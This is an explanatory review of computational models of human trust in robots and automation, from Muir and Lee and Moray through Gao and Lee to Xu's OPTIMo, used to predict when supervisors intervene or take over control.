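# Computational trust models for predicting human intervention in human-robot interaction

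## What an intervention is and how trust enters a model as a hidden state

A computational trust model describes mathematically how much a person trusts a robot, how that trust changes as the person watches the robot work, and what the person does as a result. Because nobody can observe trust directly, the models treat it as a hidden state and infer it from what the robot can record, such as its own successes and failures and the moments when the person stops it or takes over. Researchers have built such models for robot arms, drones and automated cars, often to predict when the person will next intervene.

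In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person clear a table that holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the arm starts to move towards the glass, the person must either let it carry on or pick up the glass first. The team earns 3 points if the arm clears the glass, loses 9 if the arm breaks it, and gets nothing if the person picks it up. Someone who cared only about points would stop the arm whenever its chance of success, p, was below three quarters, because the expected score of letting it try, 3p − 9(1 − p), would be negative. The arm could handle every object on the table, but newcomers did not know this and stopped it because they feared that the glass would fall.

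### Intervention, reliance and trust

An intervention happens when the supervisor, without being asked, stops the robot or does the task in its place. In driving, this is usually called a takeover. Help that the robot requests is not an intervention, even if the supervisor performs the same actions. The task in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) shows the difference. A mobile robot collects objects from grocery shelves, and on each attempt it either tries alone or asks the supervisor to steer its arm with a joystick. The supervisor can intervene only when the robot tries alone, by interrupting it and collecting the object with the same joystick.

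Reliance is the opposite behaviour, in which the supervisor lets the robot carry on. Most of the models treat the choice as yes or no, but real automation has many modes and people often rely on it to varying degrees. Lee and See concede this in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of this literature takes as its starting point.

The same review gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve his or her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

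Risk also affects whether a person intervenes. Chen and colleagues set milder payoffs for the fish can than for the glass, with 2 points for a success and a loss of 4 for a spill, so the break-even chance of success for the can is two thirds. A person who gives the arm a 70 percent chance with either object, and who wants to maximize points, will let it move the can but stop it from moving the glass, even though their opinion of the arm is the same both times. Lee and See add workload, the effort of switching the automation on, and confidence in one's own skill. Some operators also intervene out of curiosity, accepting a worse result to learn how the system behaves, and others want to hand over control but run out of time. A change of goal can lead to an intervention unrelated to trust, as when a supervisor takes the controls of a drone that is flying well because they want it to follow a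 different road.

Trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but the strength of the correlation varies widely, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* summarises studies with mixed results. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between what people reported and what they did. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability diverged from their use of it. Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions, and found a large enough gap between trust and reliance to call it a "trust reliance paradox".

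One supervisor may leave a robot alone because she trusts it, another because he is busy. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* warns that a yes-or-no reliance decision cannot distinguish these states of mind. This matters for models that use only behavioural data. A hidden variable fitted to interventions is whatever best accounts for them, so calling it trust requires separate evidence.

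### Why predict interventions

Lee and See call it disuse when people reject automation that could do the job, and misuse when they rely on automation inappropriately. Operators in some paper mills fell into disuse when they rejected their automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

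A needless intervention wastes the supervisor's effort and the robot's ability, while a missing one allows the robot to fail. A robot that can predict what the supervisor will do can act beforehand to avoid either problem, for instance by leaving the glass until later or by asking for help with a task that the supervisor would wrongly leave to it. A prediction of no intervention is therefore favorable only if the robot is likely to succeed.

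### Two conditional probabilities

In principle, a supervisor's decision can depend on everything that has happened since they began working with the robot. That is too much to model directly, since even ten attempts allow 59,049 different histories if each can end in a success, a failure or an intervention. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that trust is a compact summary of the history, so a model can predict the decision from the supervisor's current trust and the current task alone.

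The model then needs two parts, which *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) calls the trust dynamics model and the trust-behaviour model:

- P(trust now | trust before, robot performance)
- P(intervention | trust, task)

The vertical bar means "given". In the trust dynamics model, trust usually rises after the robot succeeds and falls after it fails. In the trust-behaviour model, intervention usually becomes less likely as trust rises and more likely as the stakes rise. Researchers can replace either model without changing the other.

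Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues credit John Lee and Neville Moray with a first step in this direction, an equation in which an operator's trust depends on its own previous value, the system's performance and faults. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) still uses this idea. Its model, fitted to data from 51 participants, describes trust with a linear rule whose coefficients switch, and takes samples at the robot's status updates and the supervisor's interventions.

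An intervention cuts the robot's attempt short, so the supervisor who grabs the glass never finds out how the arm would have performed. Lee and See point out that people cannot observe a machine that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, unless they rely on it. They suggest this as one reason why trust does not recover fully after the machine improves. Low trust can therefore perpetuate itself. Modellers handle the missing outcome differently. Chen and colleagues treat intervention as a third result beside success and failure, and estimate its effect on trust from data. Mangalindan and colleagues code it as a bad experience, reasoning that the supervisor must have expected a failure.

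The assumption that a trust score summarises a supervisor's experience and attitudes is strong. A supervisor who has just seen the arm drop something and one who has never much liked robots may have the same score, and the model must then predict the same behaviour from both on the next task.

### Updating a belief about trust

Since trust is hidden, the robot works with a belief, that is, a probability for each possible level of trust. It updates the belief in two steps. It first predicts how trust has moved, given what the supervisor has just seen the robot do. It then reweights each level of trust by how well that level explains what the supervisor did next. This is a Bayesian filter, and one formula covers both steps:

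$$b_t(\theta) \;\propto\; P(a_t \mid \theta, x_t)\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta \mid \theta', e_t)\, b_{t-1}(\theta')$$

In this formula, b is the belief, θ a possible level of trust now, θ′ a possible level one step earlier, e the robot's latest performance, x the present task, and a the supervisor's action, either intervening or relying. The sum is the prediction, and the factor in front reweights that prediction. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. If trust is a continuous number, an integral replaces the sum.

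As an invented example, suppose that trust is either high or low, that a supervisor intervenes on a given task with probability 0.1 when trust is high and 0.6 when it is low, and that the robot initially assigns each level a probability of 0.5. The chance of an intervention is then 0.35. If the supervisor lets the robot carry on, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.69, because not intervening is more likely when trust is high. The robot then succeeds at the task. If a success keeps high trust high with probability 0.95 and raises low trust to high with probability 0.3, the probability of high trust becomes 0.75, and the predicted chance of an intervention on the next task of the same sort falls to about 0.23.

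If the supervisor instead intervenes at the first step, the robot's belief that trust is high falls to 0.14, and the predicted probability of intervention on the next task rises to 0.53. This happens even if the supervisor's trust has not changed, because the intervention provides new evidence about how much the supervisor trusted the robot all along. A graph of the belief can therefore show a drop whether or not trust itself has fallen.

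If nearly everybody lets the robot do a safe task, such as moving a plastic bottle, a supervisor who does so reveals almost nothing about their trust. Their response when the robot moves the glass is much more informative. The filter also needs a full enough description of the task. If x omits that the supervisor has just changed the goal, the formula will count the intervention as evidence of low trust.

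### DBN, IOHMM and POMDP

Three kinds of model recur in this field, and all of them can carry this structure.

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct dependence. The same structure repeats at every time step, with an arrow from trust at one step to trust at the next. Trust can be a continuous number, and further evidence, such as an occasional questionnaire answer, can update the trust estimate at whatever step it arrives. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) cites as an example a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek that estimates each person's trust from the machine's performance and the person's behaviour.

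An input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) is a simpler member of the same family. Its hidden state has only a few levels, often high and low. In the grocery task, the inputs are the robot's action, the difficulty of the scene and the previous outcome, and the output is the supervisor's choice to rely or intervene. Fitting the model means estimating one table of probabilities for moves between levels and another for the output at each level. This doesn't require measurements of how much the supervisors trusted the robot.

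Unlike the previous two models, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is used to choose the robot's actions. Mangalindan and colleagues describe it as an extension of an IOHMM in which the robot controls some of the inputs. The designer adds a reward for each outcome and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every combination of belief and visible situation. Chen and colleagues use the term trust-POMDP when trust is the hidden part of the state. In such a model, an action can be worth taking for its immediate reward, for what the supervisor's reaction will reveal, or for its effect on later trust.

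The planner does not need both steps of the filter. In Mangalindan and colleagues' version, an intervention counts as a bad experience and changes the belief through the trust dynamics, with no separate reweighting by the supervisor's choice.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. Chen and colleagues used four questions from a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines. After every object, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. The four ratings were averaged into one trust score, which the model treats as the person's hidden trust plus random error.

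Answering four questions after every action is feasible in an experiment but impractical in most real work. Guo and Yang note that people under time pressure may not have enough attention left to answer, and that most earlier studies asked only once, usually at the end. A single rating does not show whether the supervisor's trust rose or fell to reach that level. A less demanding method gives the supervisor buttons to report that trust has increased, decreased or stayed the same. This records changes as they happen but does not record the starting level, and pressing buttons is still an extra task.

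Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, without asking people about it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) urge caution about what each method captures. In the model of trust they use, which comes from organisational research, self-reports can capture the attitude, whereas behaviour captures the risk a person actually takes. Researchers can also infer the attitude from physiological signals such as brain activity, but Mangalindan and colleagues point out that equipment such as an electrode cap limits where they can do this. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists recall bias among the faults of questionnaires and recommends pairing them with behavioural measures.

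### Predicting reported trust and predicting interventions

Papers in this field often say that a model "predicts trust", which can obscure what the researchers tested. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Their model uses the drones' successes and failures, along with some of a person's earlier ratings, to predict that person's later ratings. Its score is the typical difference between predicted and reported trust. The model has no variable for intervention, so even a perfect score would not show when a person would take over. Predicting that would require adding a model linking trust to behaviour and testing it separately.

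The other test is to predict whether the supervisor will intervene on the next task and compare the prediction with what happens. If supervisors intervene on one task in ten, a program that always predicts "no intervention" is right 90 percent of the time. A trust-free model is harder to beat, because it accounts for people stopping the arm more often at the glass than at the bottles, but has no variable for trust. A hidden trust variable is worth including only if it improves on predictions made from the task alone, so Chen and colleagues fitted a trust-free model alongside their own.

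A model can pass this test even if its hidden variable tracks caution, tiredness or confidence with a joystick rather than trust. One check is to estimate the hidden state from behaviour alone and then compare it with the trust those people reported, as Mangalindan and colleagues did.

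## 1989 to 2013: trust, self-confidence and the return to manual control

Researchers studying industrial automation were the first to include trust as a variable in equations. In the late 1980s Bonnie Muir, whose questionnaire Chen and colleagues later used, began testing operators on a computer simulation of a process plant. Automatic controllers ran the equipment, and the operator could intervene at any time by switching to manual control.

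*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which operators rated their trust in the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered them. There was a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators left controllers running when they trusted them and did the work by hand when they didn't. They also monitored trusted automation less, so a trusting operator may miss a fault and fail to intervene.

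The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2021, and records it as failed. The original study had found that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. In the replication, which used undergraduates and a simulated pasteurizer, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. The participants also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike those in the original study. These differences concern what trust is based on and how much people use automation overall, so they do not show that trust and use are unrelated.

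### Trust as a time series

John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated pasteurization plant to study how trust changes from one trial to the next. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on this plant. In the first, both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials.

Lee and Moray described this lag with an autoregressive moving average vector model, or ARMAV, a standard statistical tool for quantities that depend on their own past and on other changing quantities. According to Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, the analysis showed that trust depends on the current performance of the system and the current size of the fault, and also on recent values of performance, fault size and trust. If "recent" means one trial back, the equation has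 this form:

$$T_t = \phi T_{t-1} + \alpha_0 P_t + \alpha_1 P_{t-1} + \beta_0 F_t + \beta_1 F_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here T is trust, P is performance, F is the size of the fault, and ε is random error. The researcher estimates the other coefficients from the data. The coefficient φ measures inertia, or how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. A value of 0.5 fitted Lee and Moray's data well. With that value, and ignoring the effects of earlier performance and faults, a fault that lowers trust by 20 points and then disappears leaves trust 10 points low after one trial, 5 after two and 2.5 after three.

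This equation models how trust changes over time, but it does not yet treat trust as a hidden state. T is the operator's own rating, so the model can be fitted with ordinary statistical methods and does not need a probability distribution over possible trust levels. To keep running, it needs regular ratings from the operator, unless its own predictions are fed back in as the previous trust.

### Trust minus self-confidence

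An operator who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if she expects to do worse herself. Lee and Moray therefore asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well. In an analysis published in 1994, they found that the use of automatic control depended on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on how much the operator had used automatic control before, and on a personal bias for or against automation. In symbols:

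$$A_t = \phi_A A_{t-1} + \gamma\,(T_t - S_t) + \kappa_i + \eta_t$$

A is the share of the trial spent in automatic control, S is self-confidence, κ is the bias of operator i, and η is random error. The coefficient γ weights the gap between trust and self-confidence. This is a trust-behaviour model in which an operator may intervene because trust has fallen or because self-confidence has risen. A robot that records only the intervention cannot distinguish these causes, and some later models represent self-confidence as a separate hidden state.

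In Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. The third experiment replicated the result with different faults and showed that the fitted biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. But the percentages do not show how much of the accuracy is due to trust, because operators tend to stay in the mode they are already in, and a model that includes previous use would predict fairly well even without trust.

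Operators strongly tended to switch to manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, though this work is commonly summarized as if they always did. They seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial. They mostly used it throughout when trust was higher, and worked manually throughout when self-confidence was higher. A straight line fits this behaviour poorly, and an S-shaped logistic curve fits it better. Habit and bias also shift the point at which a person switches, so two operators with the same gap between trust and self-confidence can make different choices.

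*The dynamics of trust* reports two simulated process-control experiments that compared automation with human partners. Trust had the same kind of relationship with task allocation in both cases, but the relationship was weaker when the partner was human.

### A choice with inertia

Gao and Lee wanted a model that fit the data and also described how an operator reaches a decision. They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory of how people choose. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes of a choice while a preference builds up, and the person acts once the preference passes a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions, so Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

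The operator in their model has an estimate, Ĉ, of the automation's capability, C. How the estimate changes depends on whether the operator can currently see how well the automation works:

$$\hat C_n = \hat C_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{k_1}\,(C_{n-1} - \hat C_{n-1}) \quad \text{if the operator can see it}$$

$$\hat C_n = \hat C_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{k_0}\,(\hat C_0 - \hat C_{n-1}) \quad \text{if not}$$

In the first case the estimate moves towards the true capability, and it moves faster when the display is clear (a small k₁). In the second it drifts back towards the operator's initial opinion. Trust then follows the estimate with a lag:

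$$T_n = (1-w)\,T_{n-1} + w\,\hat C_n + \varepsilon_n$$

A small w means high inertia. Self-confidence, S, follows the same rules, with the operator's manual capability in place of the automation's capability. The preference for automatic control is T − S. An operator in automatic mode takes over when the preference falls below −θ, and an operator in manual mode hands control back when it rises above θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

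An invented example shows what the thresholds do. It uses w = 0.5, k₁ = 2 and θ = 0.27, all values that Gao and Lee used, and leaves out the random term. Trust is 1 and self-confidence is 0.7 when a fault cuts the automation's capability from 1 to 0.2. Over the next four steps, trust falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.35. It is below self-confidence by the second step, but the operator does not take over until the fourth, when trust minus self-confidence falls below −0.27.

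Suppose the automation recovers fully at that moment and self-confidence stays at 0.7. If the operator can see the recovery, automatic control resumes after seven steps. If the operator can see it only by using the automation, the estimate returns slowly towards its initial value, and with k₀ = 50, another of Gao and Lee's settings, the return takes about 160 steps. Some automation avoids this problem because operators can check its output without acting on it, as an air traffic controller can with radar. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments and incompletely in others.

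Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurizer for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began in automatic mode. Faults affected the automatic controls in one block of trials and the manual controls in another, and grew larger during each block. Half of the design used a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half used meaningless noise. They simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how the operators divided their time between modes.

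The simulated choices also followed a logistic curve:

$$\text{chance of automatic control} = \frac{100\%}{1 + e^{-5.13\,(T - S + 0.09)}}$$

When trust equals self-confidence, the predicted chance of automatic control is 61 percent, which reflects a bias towards automation. The chance rises to 95 percent when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.5, and falls to 11 percent when self-confidence exceeds trust by the same amount.

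Gao and Lee chose several of the settings by searching for values that fitted the same data, which makes the fit weaker evidence for the model. They also tried extreme settings in one of the four conditions, where the chosen values explained 79 percent of the variance. Removing the threshold cut this to 6 percent, and raising the threshold to 0.7 cut it to 4 percent. With w set to 1, so that trust follows the estimate with no lag of its own, the model still explained 77 percent. In that condition, the data strongly supported a reluctance to switch modes but provided little evidence on whether trust itself has inertia.

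Trust ratings test the model more directly. In the same condition, the model's average trust correlated at 0.90 with the average rating of six participants, and its self-confidence at 0.86. When noise replaced the informative sound, the correlation for self-confidence fell to 0.47, largely because one participant's confidence collapsed when the faults began. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test, and that one known number can rarely describe the capability of real automation.

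### Robots that fail early or late

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) doubted that lessons from a setting as structured as a pasteurizer would carry over unchanged to robots in the open world. Their participants guided a real robot through a slalom course while also doing a second task, which kept them busy enough to need the robot's autonomy. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode with less autonomy. The robot became unreliable at preset places, either early, midway or late in the run. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of errors so far and the penalty.

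The drops in reliability affected trust, how often and when people switched modes, and how well people thought they had performed. In a regression, participants' trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a problem for any model in which trust depends only on the robot's successes and failures.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data to find signs of falling trust that a robot could detect by itself. Participants switched modes 181 times in the runs with a drop in the middle, 125 times in those with an early drop and 94 times in those with a late one. These counts include switches in both directions, so they are not counts of interventions.

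The evidence on how quickly people switched away from autonomy is mixed. In the main analysis, participants took twice as long to switch after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early one. But among switches that followed a warning, the delay since the last warning was longest in the early-drop runs. Kaniarasu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants were slow to recognise an early problem. This second result is based on fewer than 40 switches.

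People who had received more warnings before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that participants could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. Part of the pattern may also arise because people who leave a failing robot in control for longer receive more warnings. Under either explanation, low trust did not reliably lead people to take back control.

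### The area under the trust curve

The 2012 experiment measured trust with a questionnaire after each run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues point out in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013) that a questionnaire given after the run doesn't show how trust changes during it, and that people may give too much weight to what happened first or last.

Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco therefore had participants report at regular intervals, by pressing a button, whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Each report counts as +1, −1 or 0. Adding up the reports gives a curve of trust over time, and the area under the trust curve (AUTC) condenses the run into one number:

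$$T_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad \text{AUTC} = \sum_{k} T_k\,\Delta t$$

Here r is a report and Δt is the time between reports. Suppose a run has ten reports, one per minute. A participant who reports a decrease at the second and third prompts, and no change otherwise, ends at −2 with an area of −17. If the decreases come at the eighth and ninth prompts instead, the final value is still −2 but the area is −5. The area therefore reflects how long trust stayed low, which a final rating does not. An early failure will also lower the score more than a late one, even if both cause the same loss of trust. A difference in AUTC alone therefore does not show that people react more strongly to early failures.

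According to a summary of the research project on Grantome, a database of research grants, failures affected trust directly and immediately. Feedback about the robot's status could improve trust but increased the operator's workload. Reducing operators' awareness of the robot's situation increased their trust, which is a reason not to treat higher trust as a goal in itself. The design advice that Desai and Yanco drew from their experiments included keeping a robot stable and reliable while its user is still new to it.

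### What a robot still could not infer

None of these methods gave a robot a running estimate of one supervisor's trust. ARMAV worked from trial to trial, and the pasteurizer trials in Gao and Lee's data lasted four minutes each. But the driver of a mobile robot may take over and hand back control several times within a minute. Button presses measured trust more often but interrupted the operator. Desai and Yanco also built a regression model that related trust to many features of the operator, robot and task, but acknowledged that it had limited ability to predict trust as it changed.

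The models also did not represent uncertainty about a person's trust. ARMAV has an error term, and Gao and Lee's simulations produce a spread of behaviour across 100 operators, but neither was used to work out how sure a robot should be about a particular person's trust. A single estimate of 0.6 could rest on good evidence of moderate trust or on hardly any evidence, and the robot would have no way to distinguish the two.

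Above all, the equations used trust to predict intervention, but not the reverse. If an operator unexpectedly took over, Gao and Lee's model changed what the operator could see next but did not revise its estimate of the operator's earlier trust in the automation. Kaniarasu and colleagues came closest to using the switch to manual control as evidence, by proposing the delay after a warning and the number of earlier warnings as signs of lost trust. Yet 361 of the 400 switches in their data had no prior warning, so a robot would have had neither sign for most switches.

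## 2015 to 2016: inferring trust from interventions second by second

In 2015 Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which can also infer trust from interventions. It is a dynamic Bayesian network that updates its estimate of one supervisor's trust every few seconds, using an intervention as evidence that trust is low or has just dropped. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), a paper on robots that plan with estimates of trust, calls OPTIMo pioneering. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), gives the fullest account of the model, including its equations, the user studies behind it, and a robot that slows down when estimated trust falls.

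### Two studies with a simulated drone

Xu's robot finds a boundary in its camera image, such as the side of a road or a coastline, and steers along it. The supervisor watches the same image and can take over the steering at any moment.

In the first study, 30 people supervised short flights of a simulated drone along rural roads. For ten seconds in some flights, Xu made the software worse at recognising the road. Trust fell on average when this happened on a straight stretch, but rose slightly when it happened at an intersection. Xu had told the participants that the robot could not choose between roads, and believes they therefore did not blame it.

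Personal characteristics, such as driving experience and attitudes to automation, accounted for more of the change in trust than the events of the flight did. A robot would not normally know these characteristics, so Xu also fitted an equation without them. For new people, its predictions of the change in trust had a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. Xu decided that each supervisor needed a separate model.

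The second study provided the data for OPTIMo. Twenty-one robotics researchers supervised the drone through ten short sessions over satellite images of highways, forest paths, coastlines and fjords. They took over steering by pushing a gamepad stick and gave control back by letting go. The robot learned from these corrections by adjusting its settings to match them. Every 5 to 10 seconds, a prompt encouraged participants to report, by pressing a button, whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. After each session they rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

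Xu tested which events in a session were associated with its trust rating. The F statistic compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, and is near 1 when the factor has no effect. Intervention frequency had an F of 76.2, while the robot's own record of its failures had an F of 3.02, which is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.08).

One likely reason is that the robot recorded a failure only when it found no boundary at all. If it followed the wrong boundary, it recorded no failure, even when the supervisor took over steering. Interventions therefore carry information about the robot's performance that its own records lack, which could explain part of the difference even if trust played no role. The ratings also came at the end of each session, so people who had just steered a lot may have rated the robot lower because of it.

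The participants flew every route twice. Their intervention rates did not differ significantly between the first and second flights (p = 0.14), but their trust ratings clearly changed. Xu takes this as a reason to model how trust develops over time. It is also a problem for the model, because if trust strongly affected interventions, this change in trust should have changed how often people intervened.

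### The equations

OPTIMo divides the work into short windows, usually of three seconds, and records up to five quantities in each:

- p, the robot's performance, from 0 if it produced no steering commands to 1 if it produced one for every camera frame
- i, which is 1 if the supervisor steered at any point in the window and 0 otherwise
- e, which is 1 if the task switched to a new boundary and 0 otherwise
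- c, the trust button that the supervisor pressed, if any (+1, 0 or −1)
- f, the supervisor's trust rating, if there was one

At one point the thesis defines p as the share of failed frames, but its equations and worked example require p to be the share of successful frames.

The trust dynamics model is a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, so that trust, t, stays on the scale. Its spread is σ and its centre is:

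$$\mu_k = t_{k-1} + \omega_{tb} + \omega_{tp}\,p_k + \omega_{td}\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

The first weight, ω_tb, is a drift in trust that applies whatever the robot does. The second measures how much trust depends on current performance, and the third measures how much it depends on a change in performance. Xu included the third weight because several participants said their trust shifted when the robot did something unpredictable.

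The trust-behaviour model is a logistic curve, S, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P(i_k = 1) = S\big(\omega_{ib} + \omega_{it}\,t_k + \omega_{id}\,(t_k - t_{k-1}) + \omega_{ie}\,e_k\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Each of the four terms represents a reason to intervene. The first is personal bias, since some people like to steer no matter what happens. The other three terms represent low trust, a recent drop in trust, and an outside cause, such as a switch from following a road to following a coastline.

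The second equation does not include performance, so if the robot visibly fails and the supervisor corrects it, OPTIMo can explain the correction only through trust, bias or a task switch. The model does not separately represent a supervisor who still trusts the robot but sees that it needs a small correction. The first equation does not include task switches, so a failure at an intersection lowers estimated trust as much as any other failure, even though the first study had found that people did not react that way.

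Button presses provide evidence about changes in trust. The probability that the supervisor reports a gain is:

$$P(c_k = +1) = \beta + (1 - 3\beta)\,S\big(\kappa\,[t_k - t_{k-1} - o]\big)$$

Here o is the rise in trust at which a report becomes likely, and κ sets how sharply the probability increases around that point. The equation for a reported loss is the same with the sign of the change reversed, and "unchanged" gets the remaining probability. β allows for wrong presses. Several participants had found it hard not to press "gained" or "lost" when prompted, even though Xu had told them to press "unchanged" by default. The model treats each rating as the hidden trust plus random error with a spread of 0.1.

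### Filtering, smoothing and fitting

OPTIMo updates its belief, b, by the usual prediction and reweighting of a Bayesian filter:

$$b_k(t_k) \;\propto\; \int O(t_k, t_{k-1})\; P(t_k \mid t_{k-1}, p_k, p_{k-1})\; b_{k-1}(t_{k-1})\; dt_{k-1}$$

O is the probability of everything the supervisor did in the window, which always includes whether they intervened and sometimes includes a button press or a rating. O is inside the integral because a drop in trust depends on both the previous and present levels. Xu's program approximates the integral by dividing the trust scale into 300 narrow bins. At the start, every level of trust is equally likely, because participants found it hard to say how much they trusted a robot they had never used.

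This filtered belief uses only past and present evidence, so a robot can compute it while it works. A second calculation, called smoothing, runs on a finished recording and also uses later evidence. If a supervisor grabs the stick 30 seconds into a flight, smoothing can lower the trust estimate at 27 seconds, while filtering can lower only the estimates from 30 seconds onwards.

Xu fits ten weights to each person with hard expectation-maximisation, which starts from random weights and repeats two steps. First it computes the smoothed beliefs and treats the average trust in each window as the true value. Then it adjusts the weights to make this path of trust, and everything the supervisor did, as probable as possible. The method is called "hard" because it uses one path instead of averaging over all of them. It can settle on a poor solution, so Xu runs it from several starting points.

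Each person's training data cover five sessions and include only five trust ratings. Between ratings, the estimated trust path depends mostly on interventions and button presses, so the fit can make estimated trust dip in exactly the windows when the supervisor intervened. Xu set the spread σ to 0.005 by hand because fitting it made the models overconfident.

### One supervisor's weights

Xu publishes the weights of one participant. The three weights for trust dynamics are −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. While the robot works well, trust rises by −0.0089 + 0.0153 = 0.0064 per three-second window. When the robot fails, trust falls by 0.0089 + 0.0029 = 0.0118 in the first window and by 0.0089 in each later window of the failure.

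With these numbers, trust rises from 0.5 to the top of the scale in just under four minutes if the robot keeps working well. Trust holds steady only if the robot works about 58 percent of the time. If the robot does slightly better or worse than that, trust eventually reaches the top or bottom of the scale. People's trust tends to settle as they get to know a robot. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) objects that dynamic Bayesian networks lack a mathematical framework to describe this.

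The weights for intervention are 131.2 for bias, −157.1 for trust, −9,887 for a change in trust and 83.84 for a task switch. If trust holds steady at 0.8 and the task has not switched, the probability of an intervention is:

$$S(131.2 - 157.1 \times 0.8) = S(5.52) = 0.996$$

The probability of intervention falls abruptly, from 99 percent at a trust of 0.806 to 1 percent at 0.864. The supervisor would nearly always intervene at a trust of 0.8, which most people would consider high.

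But trust is rarely steady in this model, and changes in trust are weighted so heavily that they usually determine whether the model predicts an intervention. If trust is 0.8 and rising at the normal 0.0064 per window, the predicted probability of an intervention is practically zero. If trust drops by 0.004 in a window, the model predicts that the supervisor will almost certainly intervene, even at full trust.

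The robot cannot observe such small changes, so it has to average over them. This makes the switch more gradual, because the spread of 0.005 is almost as large as the normal rise. The table gives the probability of an intervention, calculated from the fitted weights, if the robot knows the previous level of trust exactly.

| Previous trust | Robot working | First window of a failure | Robot working, task switches |
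|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 98% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 29% | over 99% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 65% | over 99% | 98% |

The table also shows that the robot learns most about a supervisor's trust from an intervention it did nothing to provoke. Suppose the robot estimates that this supervisor's trust was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. If the supervisor intervenes while the robot is working well, the probability of the higher value falls from 50 to about 10 percent. If the supervisor intervenes at the start of a failure, the probability stays at about 50 percent, because this supervisor would have intervened at either level of trust.

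If trust is already known to have been 0.9, even an unprovoked intervention changes the estimate little. The new estimate is about 0.897, compared with 0.906 without any evidence from the supervisor's behaviour.

### How well the model predicts

For this participant, Xu trained the model on the first five sessions and tested it on the other five. It was right about interventions in 72 percent of the windows and about button presses in 70 percent, and its typical error on the trust ratings was 0.09.

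The 72 percent is hard to judge because Xu gives it without the share of windows that contained an intervention. The best clue is Xu's remark that intervention periods in this study came about 15 seconds, or five windows, apart on average. If each period touched one window, interventions would fill about a fifth of the windows, and always predicting "no intervention" would be right about 80 percent of the time. If each touched two, that figure would fall to about 60 percent. OPTIMo could therefore be better or worse than this simple rule. Base rates clearly matter when windows are much longer. Accuracy rose with windows of 150 seconds, about the length of a session, which Xu attributes to "statistical degeneracy".

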